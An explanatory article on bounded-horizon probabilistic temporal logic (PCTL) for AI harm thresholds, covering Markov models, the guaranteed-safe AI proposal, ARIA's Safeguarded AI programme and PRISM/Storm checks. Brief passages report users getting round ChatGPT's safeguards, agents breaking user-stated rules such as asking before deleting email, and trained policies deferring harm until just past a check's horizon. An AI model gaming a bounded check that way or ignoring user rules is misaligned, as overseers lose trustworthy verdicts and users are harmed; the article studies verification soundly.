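# Bounded-horizon probabilistic temporal logic for AI harm thresholds

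## Markov models, harm states and the guaranteed-safe AI proposal

A harm threshold for an AI system is an upper limit on the probability that the system causes a specified harm within a specified time, for instance "at most one chance in a thousand over the next 10,000 steps". Engineers can write such limits exactly in probabilistic temporal logic, a family of formal languages. A program called a probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, determines whether a formula in one of these languages is true of a given mathematical model. For models that move in discrete steps, the usual language is PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson set out in 1994.

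The logic is much older than the idea of applying it to AI harm in general. That idea draws heavily on a 2024 proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI, which is easier to follow once the underlying models are understood.

### Markov chains and harm states

A Markov chain describes a system that moves at random between states, one step at a time, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. If there are finitely many states, these probabilities form a table P, where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ and each row adds up to 1. Multiplying the entries along a run gives the probability of that run, given its starting state. Multiplying the starting distribution by P T times gives the distribution over states after T steps.

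Although transitions in a Markov model depend only on the present state, a modeller can put whatever matters about the past into that state. A robot's state can hold its battery level and its count of failed attempts as well as its position. However, each added variable multiplies the number of states.

The modeller gives states meaning by attaching words, called labels, to some of them. For example, the modeller might attach the label "collision" to every state in which the positions of two vehicles overlap. A harm state is a state labelled "harm". The modeller also makes it absorbing, meaning that its only transition leads back to itself with probability 1, so a run that enters it stays there.

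Treating harm states as absorbing, so that a run never leaves one, greatly simplifies the arithmetic, because a run has come to harm by step T exactly when it is in a harm state at step T. Without this convention, a run could enter a harm state at step 5 and return to normal at step 6, and a check at step 10 would miss the accident. But the convention also loses information. It ignores any further accidents or recovery after the first harm, and it counts a bruise the same as a death if both are labelled as harm.

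### Policies and a three-state example

A Markov chain has no decisions in it. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds them: in each state someone or something chooses an action, and the action then fixes the probabilities of the next state. A rule for choosing is a policy, or in the vocabulary of model checking a scheduler. A policy may consult the whole history and may randomise. The simplest kind always picks the same action in the same state. Once a policy has settled every choice, only chance remains, and what is left is a Markov chain, the induced Markov chain of that policy. (If the policy uses memory, the states of the induced chain have to include the memory.)

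A three-state model can illustrate all of this. An AI agent operates industrial equipment that is normal, is degraded or has done harm. In the normal state, the agent works either cautiously or fast. In the degraded state, it either repairs the equipment or continues without repairing it. Every run starts in the normal state. The numbers in this example are invented.

| State | Action | To normal | To degraded | To harm |
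|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | cautious | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 |
| normal | fast | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| degraded | repair | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| degraded | continue | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| harm | (no choice) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two choices in each of two states give four policies of the simplest kind, and each policy induces one chain. The chain for "cautious, repair" consists of the first, third and fifth rows of the table. No run can reach harm in one step. The only two-step route is normal to degraded to harm, which has probability 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 under this policy. Allowing a third step adds two more routes, because the run can stay in either normal or degraded for one step.

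| Policy | Harm within 2 steps | Harm within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|
| cautious, repair | 0.00001 | 0.0000209 |
| cautious, continue | 0.0001 | 0.0002899 |
| fast, repair | 0.0001 | 0.000208 |
| fast, continue | 0.001 | 0.00289 |

The two middle policies have the same probability of harm within two steps but different probabilities within three. "Continue" never returns the equipment to normal, so a run that has degraded stays exposed to harm at every later step, while "repair" usually takes it out of danger. Even in a model this small, the probability of harm is undefined without a policy and a horizon, the number of steps within which harm counts.

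### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that AI developers should have to provide such numbers. The paper's seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and several specialists in formal verification. They argue that red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a system into bad behaviour, can find failures, but a clean result does not quantify the failures that remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got round its safety measures within a day. They want AI to meet the standard applied to aircraft and nuclear plants, where a regulator can set a tolerable frequency for accidents of a given size and the builder has to show that the design stays below it.

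The guaranteed-safe AI proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model is needed because harm happens outside the machine. Without it, a proof can relate the system's outputs to its inputs, but not to what then happens to people.

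An appendix to the paper states this precisely. Let S be the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations.

- A policy π takes the sequence of past observations and actions, together with the latest observation, and returns a probability distribution over actions.
- A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. The set may contain just one distribution.
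- A specification ψ is a function from policies and world models to numbers between 0 and 1, written ψ : Π × M → [0,1], where Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models.
- A verifier for ψ is an algorithm that computes or estimates ψ(π, m). Its output is a set of values, which allows for an interval where an exact figure is out of reach.

A guaranteed-safe system is the four of these together, provided that the verifier's output falls in some permissible set.

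The equipment example fits the definition. The agent observes the state itself, so O and S are the same. The world model is the first table, with one distribution per row. The specification ψ(π, m) is the probability of reaching harm within T steps, and the permissible set is the interval from 0 to a bound p. With T = 3, the policy "fast, repair" has the value 0.000208, which passes if p is 0.001 and fails if p is 0.0001. PCTL expresses the same content but puts the bound inside the formula, so the result is a yes or a no. In the framework, the specification returns a number, which is then checked against the bound.

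Allowing a set of distributions matters most where people are involved, because nobody has a trustworthy probability for what a pedestrian or an operator will do next. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and requiring the verifier to confirm that the specification holds for each one.

The guaranteed-safe AI proposal lists PCTL as one language for writing specifications, and inequalities on reachability probabilities (the chances of ever entering given sets of states) as another. Much AI safety research expresses what a system should do as a reward function, a score for the system to maximise. A specification can include conditions that reward functions typically cannot express, such as temporal-logic formulas. It also has to be bounded, so that a system can in principle satisfy it completely and the pressure to optimise can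 stop. A harm threshold is a simple example, because once a policy's harm probability is below p, lowering it further does not satisfy the specification any better.

The paper grades possible versions of each component by how much safety they would bring, and by these grades a PCTL check is strong in verification but weak in specification. A sound upper bound on the probability of failure is level 9 on the verifier scale of 0 to 10, and the paper argues that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. A harm label in a small model amounts to a hand-written specification of a limited, tractable property, which is only level 3 on a specification scale that runs to 7. The hard part is deciding which states to label as harmful. This is manageable for two vehicles on a road, but harder for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because the answer depends on scattered facts about the person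 and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harmful. A measurable proxy for harm may track it well until a capable system starts optimising against the proxy.

To the objection that no world model will ever be accurate enough for this approach, the authors reply that a model can represent its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. Both replies seem right. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out elaborate dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing. Such models may be possible, but an accurate one might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that no human could audit.

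### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, has made the largest attempt to build the framework. David "davidad" Dalrymple, joint first author of the position paper, designed its Safeguarded AI programme and was its first director. The original thesis appeared in February 2024. In a revised version, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) noted that ordinary evaluations estimate the rate of unsafe answers on a finite set of prompts. He wanted a guarantee that, for every starting condition in an infinite family, at most p per cent of trajectories are unsafe. His example of a specification was an upper bound on the counterfactual probability that an AI controller harms someone, meaning the probability of harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing.

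The plan had three technical areas. The first would build the languages and tools for models, specifications and proofs. The second would use machine learning to train AI systems that help write the models and find the proofs, and to train controllers that could pass the check. The third would apply the results in settings such as electricity grids and clinical trials. Together they would produce a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that lets an autonomous system act only within agreed specifications.

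ARIA dropped the second area in late 2025, shortly before applications closed for an £18m award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. He now thought most of the abilities the award was meant to develop would soon arrive without it, and that the selection would more likely than not have ended with no winner.

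Dalrymple has since become technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the position paper, directs the programme. The second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which Ammann published in May 2026, moves the £18m into tooling. It gives as a further reason for the change of course that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. Applications now begin with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has abandoned a planned call for cyber-physical applications (software that controls physical processes) and is putting £22m into eight projects that use AI to prove software and hardware secure. The programme has £59m in total and runs to the end of 2027.

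The new thesis still includes harm probabilities. Ammann still describes specifications as "probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries", and still gives as the example a bound on harm relative to a do-nothing counterfactual. Theory work also continues, and the active projects on ARIA's *Funded projects* page include a framework for stochastic modelling and verification at York and a Birmingham project on proof certificates for temporal logic. But the emphasis has moved away from probability, since many proofs about a firewall or a compression library show that a certain class of bug cannot occur at all. The programme had also planned to show, in its machine-learning area, a trained controller for a significant system that had a verified probabilistic bound and outperformed uncertified rivals in simulation. ARIA cancelled that demonstration before anyone attempted it, so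 the lack of a result is not evidence for or against the idea. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) cautions that a proof of either kind is only as strong as its specification and underlying assumptions.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

The counterfactual bound in both theses requires more than a PCTL formula provides, because such a formula concerns the probabilities of one model. The bound involves two courses of events together, one in which the AI acts and one in which it does nothing, with every other unknown turning out the same way in both.

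The equipment example shows the gap. Let "fast, repair" be the AI, and let "cautious, continue" stand in for an AI that does nothing, so that the machine runs slowly and nobody repairs it. Each policy has a harm probability of exactly 0.0001 within two steps, so each passes a check at that bound. But the probability that the AI causes harm that would not otherwise have occurred depends on which machines are involved. If one machine in 10,000 has a hidden defect that leads to harm within two steps under either policy, and no other machine leads to harm that soon, this probability is zero. If harm under the AI occurs only on machines that would have been fine without it, the probability is 0.0001. Both cases are consistent with both induced chains over those two steps, so no calculation on the chains taken separately can distinguish between them.

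Dalrymple expected counterfactual queries to need an extended specification language, and Dalrymple and colleagues likewise list them separately from probabilistic temporal logic. A modeller can also express such a query in temporal logic by enlarging the model to run two copies side by side, one with the AI and one without. The modeller states which random events the copies share, then writes a formula that bounds the probability that at step T the copy with the AI is in harm and the other is not. The answer depends on the assumption about shared events, which field data alone cannot confirm because nobody observes the same run both with the AI and without it.

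## The step-bounded harm formula in PCTL and how it is checked

Within a single Markov chain, with no second course of events to compare it with, a harm threshold takes one line of PCTL:

P≤p [ F≤T harm ]

| Symbol | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| P≤p | "The probability is at most p |
| F | that at some point, now or later, |
| ≤T | but no more than T steps from now, |
| harm | the run is in a state labelled harm." |

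With T = 4 and p = 0.005, the formula is true if the chance of reaching harm in the first four steps is at most five in a thousand. The operator P limits a probability and is different from the transition table P(s, s′). F ("finally" or "future") is shorthand for a special case of the more general operator U ("until"), so the full formula is P≤p [ true U≤T harm ].

### State formulas and path formulas

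Hansson and Jonsson's logic has two kinds of formula. A state formula is true or false in a single state, as "harm" is. A path formula is true or false of a path, which is one whole run of the chain, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on without end. Lecture slides on the website of PRISM give the complete grammar in two lines, with φ for state formulas and ψ for path formulas:

φ ::= true | a | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | P∼p [ ψ ]

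ψ ::= X φ | φ U≤k φ | φ U φ

The vertical bars separate the alternatives. The letter a stands for any label, ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not", and ∼ for one of <, ≤, ≥ and >. X means "in the next state". The bounded until, U≤k, has a limit of k steps, where k is a whole number, and the plain U has no limit.

Path formulas occur only inside the P operator, which turns them into state formulas. A complete PCTL formula is therefore true or false in each state, and modellers can combine it with other state formulas. The slides give the example send → P≥0.95 [ true U≤10 deliver ], which means that if a message has just been sent, the probability that it will be delivered within 10 steps is at least 0.95.

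PCTL extends an older logic, CTL, by replacing its quantifiers "on every path" and "on some path" with the probability operator P. CTL can't express a probability threshold for harm because it ignores how likely each path is. In the equipment example, the statement "no path reaches harm within four steps" is false under all four policies, because each allows at least one such path, however improbable.

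### What the formula means on a Markov chain

Pranger (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a set of lecture slides from Graz University of Technology, defines the bounded until as follows. Write π[j] for the state that path π occupies after j steps. Then π satisfies Φ₁ U≤n Φ₂ if there is some j between 0 and n such that

- Φ₂ is true in π[j], and
- Φ₁ is true in π[k] for every k smaller than j.

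If Φ₁ is "true", the second condition always holds, so a path satisfies F≤T harm exactly when at least one of the states π[0], π[1], …, π[T] is a harm state. The count starts at 0, so T steps cover T + 1 states, and a path that starts in a harm state satisfies the formula at every horizon. In a discrete model, a strict bound is one step shorter, so F<4 covers the same steps as F≤3.

A state s then satisfies P≤p [ ψ ] if the paths that start in s and satisfy ψ have a total probability of at most p. For a bounded formula this total is an ordinary finite sum, since nothing after step T can change whether a path satisfies it. Take the policy "fast, continue", under which normal equipment degrades with probability 0.01 at each step and degraded equipment does harm with probability 0.1. Three routes lead from normal to harm within three steps:

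- normal, degraded, harm: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001
- normal, normal, degraded, harm: 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00099
- normal, degraded, degraded, harm: 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0009

They add up to 0.00289, the figure given earlier for this policy.

Without the horizon, the formula could not distinguish between the four policies. Harm is reachable from every state under each of them, and the same small risk repeated forever leads to harm with probability 1. P≤p [ F harm ] is therefore false for every p below 1, even for the most careful policy.

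### The backward recursion

Listing routes works for three states and three steps, but in a larger model the number of routes can grow exponentially with the horizon. Model checkers avoid listing them by working backwards from the end of the horizon.

Let xₖ(s) be the probability of reaching harm within k steps from state s. When no steps are left, only a run that is already in harm has come to harm:

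x₀(s) = 1 if s is a harm state, and 0 otherwise.

Now suppose that k + 1 steps are left. A harm state still has the value 1. From any other state s, the run first moves to some state s′, with probability P(s, s′), and then has k steps left. How it got to s′ makes no difference in a Markov chain, so its chance of harm from there is xₖ(s′). Adding up over all the places it might go gives

xₖ₊₁(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · xₖ(s′), with the sum running over all states s′.

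Each new value is thus an average of the previous values over the successors of s, weighted by the transition probabilities. For "fast, continue" the first four rounds give:

| Steps allowed | From normal | From degraded | From harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.00289 | 0.271 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.00557 | 0.3439 | 1 |

For example, the entry for the normal state at four steps is 0.99 × 0.00289 + 0.01 × 0.271 = 0.0055711. With p = 0.005, the formula is true in the normal state for T = 3 and false for T = 4.

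Because harm is absorbing, the same rule applies to the harm state, and each round multiplies the transition table by a column of numbers once. The answer for F≤T harm is right even if the model leaves harm states non-absorbing, because, as Pranger explains, the algorithm makes the target states absorbing before it starts. Making harm states absorbing in the model still matters for other queries, such as the probability of being in harm at exactly step T.

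Working forwards from the starting distribution gives the same number, but only for that one start. The backward method gives the value for every starting state at once, along with every shorter horizon on the way, and PCTL needs those values because its formulas can nest. Consider

P≤0.05 [ F≤4 P≥0.1 [ F≤2 harm ] ]

which limits near misses as well as accidents. It is true if the probability is at most 0.05 of entering, within four steps, a state from which harm within two more steps has a probability of at least 0.1. A checker evaluates the innermost formula first. By the two-step row of the table, it is true in degraded (0.19) and in harm, and false in normal (0.001). The checker then takes degraded and harm together as the new target and runs the recursion again. From normal, the chance of reaching either within four steps is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 0.039, so the nested formula is true.

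Each of the T rounds uses every transition once, and the program has to keep only the previous column of values. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial by developers of the Storm model checker, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) model First Orchard, a children's board game, using 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions. A horizon of 10,000 steps on a model of that size takes about 450 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a few seconds. Squaring the table repeatedly (P², P⁴, P⁸ and so on) would need far fewer rounds, but it tends to replace zeros with nonzero entries, and a full table for 22,469 states has some 505 million entries.

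The number of states is usually a bigger obstacle than the horizon. Storm can shrink a model before checking it by merging states that have the same labels and the same future behaviour, which is called bisimulation minimisation. This removed 95 per cent of the states in the Orchard model.

### The formula in PRISM and Storm

PRISM has its own small language for describing models, and Storm reads it too. The chain for "fast, continue" looks like this:

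```
dtmc

module equipment
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 normal, 1 degraded, 2 harm
  [] s=0 -> 0.99 : (s'=0) + 0.01 : (s'=1);
  [] s=1 -> 0.9 : (s'=1) + 0.1 : (s'=2);
  [] s=2 -> (s'=2);
endmodule

label "harm" = s=2;
```

The first word declares a discrete-time Markov chain. In each line with an arrow, the condition on the left picks out the states to which the line applies, and the right-hand side lists the possible next values of s with their probabilities. A separate properties file holds the formulas:

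```
const int T = 4;
const double p = 0.005;

P<=p [ F<=T "harm" ];
P=? [ F<=T "harm" ];
```

The line with P<=p is the assertion, and for these constants both programs answer false. The line with P=? is a query and returns the number 0.0055711. PRISM accepts the two files together on its command line, and either program accepts a single formula directly:

```
prism equipment.prism equipment.props
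prism equipment.prism -pf 'P=? [ F<=4 "harm" ]'
storm --prism equipment.prism --prop 'P=? [ F<=4 "harm" ]'
```

The query is not strictly PCTL, which has only true and false, as Storm's *Properties* page notes. But it is more useful than the assertion, because one number settles the assertion for every p and shows how far the probability is above or below a threshold. For both forms, PRISM normally computes values for all states but reports only the one for the initial state, according to *Property Specification*, the PRISM manual's chapter on formulas. For an MDP, the query has to be Pmax=? or Pmin=?, because the number depends on the policy.

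A harm formula can pass for bad reasons, some of which are visible in the output. If no reachable state has the label "harm", for instance because the label is defined incorrectly, the probability is 0 and the formula passes at every threshold. Storm prints the number of states that carry each label it has used, so users can detect this problem by looking for a count of zero next to "harm".

Missing transitions are a subtler danger. When PRISM finds a reachable state with no outgoing transitions, it adds a self-loop by default and prints a warning. If the equipment model left out the line for s=1, degraded equipment would stay degraded for ever, harm would become unreachable, and the query would return 0, with only the warning in the log to indicate the error.

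The meaning of a step also depends on the model. Volk and colleagues split each round of the Orchard game into two steps, a throw of the die and a move. A bound of F<=40 therefore covers 20 rounds, while the average game lasts between 20.9 and 22.3 rounds, depending on how the players choose. Anyone who mistook steps for rounds would set a bound too short to reach the end of a typical game. Volk and colleagues attach a counter to the throws and bound its value instead. The same confusion can arise in a model of an AI agent if one action, such as a call to an outside program, takes several transitions.

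### Staying safe for T steps

Safety requirements often come in the positive form: the system must stay safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − p. In temporal logic this is

P≥1−p [ G≤T ¬harm ]

where G, for "globally", means "in every state from now on", and G≤T means "in every state up to step T". It is the same requirement as P≤p [ F≤T harm ]. Take any path and look at its first T + 1 states. Either at least one of them is a harm state, and the path satisfies F≤T harm, or none is, and it satisfies G≤T ¬harm. No path satisfies both or neither, so the two probabilities add up to 1. For "fast, continue" and T = 4 they are 0.0055711 and 0.9944289. The harm probability is at most p exactly when the safety probability is at least 1 − p. (A strict limit stays strict: less than p becomes more than 1 − p.)

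PRISM accepts both versions. Storm's page on properties lists G only without a step bound, so the F version is safer if a specification has to run on both tools.

Two mistakes are easy to make when rewriting the harm formula P≤p [ F≤T harm ] as a safety requirement. The first is to write P≥1−p [ F≤T ¬harm ], which is true whenever the run starts outside harm, because it only requires a harm-free state at some point within T steps and step 0 already is one. The second is to negate the whole harm formula, which gives P>p [ F≤T harm ] and means that the system exceeds its threshold.

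### Harm before the task is finished

Many AI systems work on one task at a time, and a developer may want to count only the harm that occurs while the task is going on. The general until expresses this:

P≤p [ ¬finished U≤T harm ]

A path now counts only if it reaches harm within T steps without first passing through a finished state. Harm in the step in which the task finishes still counts if the state carries both labels, because "not finished" has to be true only in the earlier states. In the recursion, harm states keep the value 1, finished states that are not harm states get the value 0 in every round, and the rest average over their successors as before.

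Every path that satisfies the until formula also satisfies F≤T harm, so the until formula's probability is never larger. The two probabilities are equal if finished states are absorbing, because nothing can then happen after completion. They differ when the model continues after completion.

Repairing the degraded equipment is a task of this kind. Suppose the policy is "fast, repair", the count starts in the degraded state, and "finished" means that the equipment is back to normal. The two forms give the same probability for horizons of one or two steps, because harm after a completed repair takes at least three steps: back to normal, degraded again, then harm. From three steps on, the probabilities differ, and the difference grows with the horizon.

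| Horizon T | Harm within T steps | Harm within T steps, before the repair is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0109 | 0.0109 |
| 4 | 0.01118 | 0.01099 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 0.01099 |

The right-hand column levels off at 1/91, the chance that this one repair ends in harm. The middle column keeps rising because it includes every later breakdown. Both columns are correct, but they measure different things, and a developer who quotes 0.011 as the system's risk over 10,000 steps understates it by a factor of about 60. The result also depends on the starting state. From the normal state, the until formula has probability 0 at every horizon because "finished" is already true before the first step, and PRISM would report that 0 by default.

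Plain bounded reachability is therefore the better default for a system that stays in operation. The until formula is appropriate if responsibility passes to someone else on completion, but even then it misses damage that appears only later. For example, if a coding agent installs faulty software and reports the job done, the formula does not count a fault that appears the next day. One remedy is to attach the label "finished" only after a period of observation.

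A check that covers a task only up to a certain point can miss later failures. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had two language models write the weights of small neural networks that drive a simulated taxi around a grid, then checked the networks with Storm. All six networks completed two passenger jobs with probability 1. When Gross extended the model to three jobs without changing the networks, four still finished with probability 1 and two with probability 0. Those two failed only in states after the second job, which the two-job formula did not cover.

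Gross also reversed the until, putting safety on the left and the goal on the right, as in P≥0.99 [ ¬collision U goal ]. This demands more than a limit on collisions, since the robot has to reach the goal as well as avoid accidents. A robot that never moves may satisfy P≤0.01 [ F collision ], but it cannot satisfy the until. For the taxi, the requirement was to finish both jobs and, until then, never to carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel. Of the six networks written only to finish the jobs, four met this requirement with probability 1. The other two met it with probability 0, because they always finished the jobs but on every run carried a passenger on low fuel before finishing.

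## How the horizon and the probability bound work together

A harm threshold contains two numbers, the probability bound p and the time horizon T, and neither can be interpreted without the other. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. If the rate were instead 0.4 per cent per day, about half of all bridges would collapse within six months.

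Even specialists sometimes leave out the horizon. In his first thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme, Dalrymple gives an example specification that limits a harm probability to less than 10⁻⁴ but states no period, so a reader has to assume that the world model or the definition of "harmed" contains one. The general form he gives shortly afterwards does include a start time and an end time, along with a permitted range for the probability.

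### The harm-against-horizon curve

Let f(T) be the probability of reaching harm within T steps from the starting state. A run that reaches harm within T steps has also reached it within T + 1, so f(T) never decreases as the horizon T grows.

The formula P≤p [ F≤T harm ] compares one point on this curve, f(T), with p. A pass therefore carries over to every shorter horizon and every larger bound, and a failure carries over to every longer horizon and every smaller bound. In the equipment example under "fast, continue", f(3) is 0.00289 and f(4) is 0.00557, so the bound p = 0.003 passes at T = 3 and fails at T = 4. (A model checker can also search for the largest horizon that passes.)

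Two very different systems can get identical verdicts, such as "fast, continue" and a second machine that never degrades but does harm with probability 0.001 at every step.

| Horizon T | "Fast, continue" | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0020 |
| 3 | 0.00289 | 0.0030 |
| 4 | 0.00557 | 0.0040 |
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.095 |

With p = 0.003, both machines pass at T = 3 and fail at T = 4. The second machine is twice as likely as the first to cause harm within two steps, but about one-sixth as likely within a hundred. A buyer who needs a hundred steps of service could not use the result at T = 3 to choose between them, and would choose the wrong machine by comparing f(2).

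The backward recursion yields the whole curve with almost no extra computation, and PRISM can plot it by evaluating the query P=? [ F<=T "harm" ] for a range of values of T.

Tran-Truong and Le make a similar case for AI agents in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026). They fit a Markov chain to records of an agent's runs, with success and failure as absorbing states, and show that several common reliability scores summarize one curve, the probability of success by each step. On seven sets of controlled test data, the fitted curve differed from the curve of held-out runs by at most 0.053. That is accurate enough to compare success rates of 70 and 80 per cent, but an error of that size would be 53 times a harm bound of 0.001.

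### Constant hazard and other shapes

The hazard at a step is the probability that harm occurs at that step, given that it has not occurred before. The second machine has a constant hazard, which is the simplest case. If the hazard is always q, the chance of getting through T steps unharmed is (1 − q)^T, and so

f(T) = 1 − (1 − q)^T.

While qT is small, f(T) is close to qT, so doubling the horizon about doubles the risk. If q is one in a million, f(T) is about 0.001 at a thousand steps, 0.01 at ten thousand and 0.63 at a million. An agent that takes one step per second reaches a million steps in under twelve days.

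The formula also gives bounds when the hazard varies. If the hazard never exceeds q, whatever has happened so far, f(T) is at most 1 − (1 − q)^T. If it never drops below ε, f(T) is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^T. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove the lower bound for language-model agents without assuming that steps are independent.

Harm is certain in the long run if the sum of the hazards over all steps is infinite. A positive hazard at every step is not enough, because the hazards may shrink too quickly. For instance, if the hazard at step k is 1/(k + 1), the probability of harm within T steps is f(T) = T/(T + 1), which approaches 1. If the hazard is 1/(k + 1)², f(T) never exceeds one half.

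Putting a measured failure rate into the constant-hazard formula is risky, however. Shen and colleagues tested agents on tasks with a safety rule, such as asking before deleting any email, that the user had stated many turns earlier. GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule in 12.4 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent when the current request repeated the rule. If every such task carried a hazard of 0.124, the chance of at least one violation in ten tasks would be 0.73. If instead the agent always broke the rule in 12.4 per cent of situations and never in the rest, the chance of a violation when it met the same situation ten times would still be 0.124, because every repetition would have the same outcome.

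The same ambiguity has complicated research on how often AI agents fail at long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measured task length by the time a human needs, and found that the tasks an agent completes 80 per cent of the time are four to six times shorter than those it completes half the time. Toby Ord then proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents have a constant hazard per minute of task length, which predicts a ratio of about three. He withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after a new analysis found that a hazard that declines during a task fitted the data better.

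That conclusion may also be wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce the same curve as a declining hazard. This happens because runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, so the remaining runs are mostly on easy tasks. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. In one release of the data, such runs are evidence against a declining hazard for five leading models, but only under assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. In a later release, the result depends on how the researchers obtained the human times.

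Causing harm is different from failing at a task, but it is just as hard to extrapolate. Suppose tests establish that f(1,000) = 0.001. If the hazard is constant, f(1,000,000) is 0.63. If the hazard declines in the way Ord describes (a Weibull curve, f(T) = 1 − exp(−(T/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k is about 0.6), it is 0.06. If the hazard rises, with k = 1.5, harm is practically certain. A check at a short horizon therefore can't replace one at a long horizon unless we know something about the shape of the curve.

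### Harm just past the horizon

A machine that does nothing for T steps and then causes harm with certainty at step T + 1 has zero probability of causing harm within T steps, so it passes at every bound, including p = 0. Plotting the harm probability for horizons up to T doesn't reveal the problem, because the curve stays at zero through T and jumps to 1 at T + 1.

Training an agent under a time limit can produce similar behaviour even if nobody intends it. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a game with two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap that gives the agent a penalty of 1 at every later step. An agent that knows how much time is left does best by staying in A until the last step and then jumping, because the game ends before any penalty applies.

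The same thing happened in a physics simulation, where Pardo and colleagues trained a one-legged robot to travel as far as possible in a limited time. The robot learned to throw itself forward at the end, which they call a "photo finish". It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

These agents were maximising a reward and had no harm bound to satisfy. But training a policy until it passes P≤p [ F≤T harm ] creates the same incentive, because delaying harm until step T + 1 satisfies the formula as well as preventing it does.

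Harm can also fall outside the horizon without any such incentive. Suppose the horizon is 1,000 steps, an agent deletes the only backup of a database at step 900, and the disk holding the database fails at step 5,000. The formula doesn't count this run as harmful, because the data is lost after the horizon even though the irreversible act happened within it.

### Labelling the point of no return

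One remedy is to attach the harm label to the point of no return instead of to the damage. In the database example, the harm state becomes "no backup exists", and the run counts as harmful from step 900. In the two-state game, the harm state becomes B, and a jump counts as harm whenever it happens.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call such states irrecoverable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) defines an irrecoverable state as one that is not itself a safety violation but leads to one no matter what actions follow. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) adds a time limit, calling a state k-irrecoverable if a violation is certain within k steps no matter what actions follow.

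Both definitions assume that actions have predictable results, so they need adjusting for a probabilistic model. In the equipment example, harm is certain to occur eventually from every state under every policy, so the definition without a time limit would label even normal equipment as irrecoverable. The modeller therefore has to choose a second horizon and a second probability. For instance, the modeller could label a state irrecoverable if even the best policy leaves a probability of at least 0.5 of harm within the next 100 steps. Applying this label requires knowing what happens after step T, which a short horizon was supposed to make unnecessary.

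A label placed too early also raises false alarms. Suppose the modeller labels degraded equipment as harm. Under "fast, continue" this is reasonable, because degraded equipment always ends in harm. Under "fast, repair", 90 out of 91 breakdowns end with the equipment back to normal, yet the label counts all 91 as harm.

Pardo and colleagues' solution for training suggests a less drastic option. When a time limit cuts a run short, they add an estimate of the future reward from the state in which the run stopped. With this change, a robot trained on episodes of 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. Similarly, a harm check can start the backward recursion with the probability of later harm instead of the usual 0. If we leave out later breakdowns, that probability for a breakdown still in progress at step T is 1 under "continue" and 1/91 under "repair".

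| Policy, with T = 4 | Harm within T steps | Adding harm from a breakdown in progress at T | Labelling "degraded" as harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast, continue | 0.0056 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| fast, repair | 0.00032 | 0.00044 | 0.039 |

For "fast, continue", both remedies show a risk seven times larger than the plain formula does. For "fast, repair", the early label overstates the risk about ninetyfold compared with the middle column, and it assigns a careful policy the same risk as a careless one.

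When nobody knows the dynamics well enough to label irrecoverable states, researchers use approximations, which involve similar compromises:

- *Leave no Trace* (2017) treats a robot as stuck once N attempts to return it to a safe state have failed. A larger N means fewer unnecessary interventions, but a robot that really is stuck stays that way for longer.
- *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) asks whether a backup controller can bring the system back to a safe region within N steps. A small N saves computation but rejects states from which recovery is merely slow.
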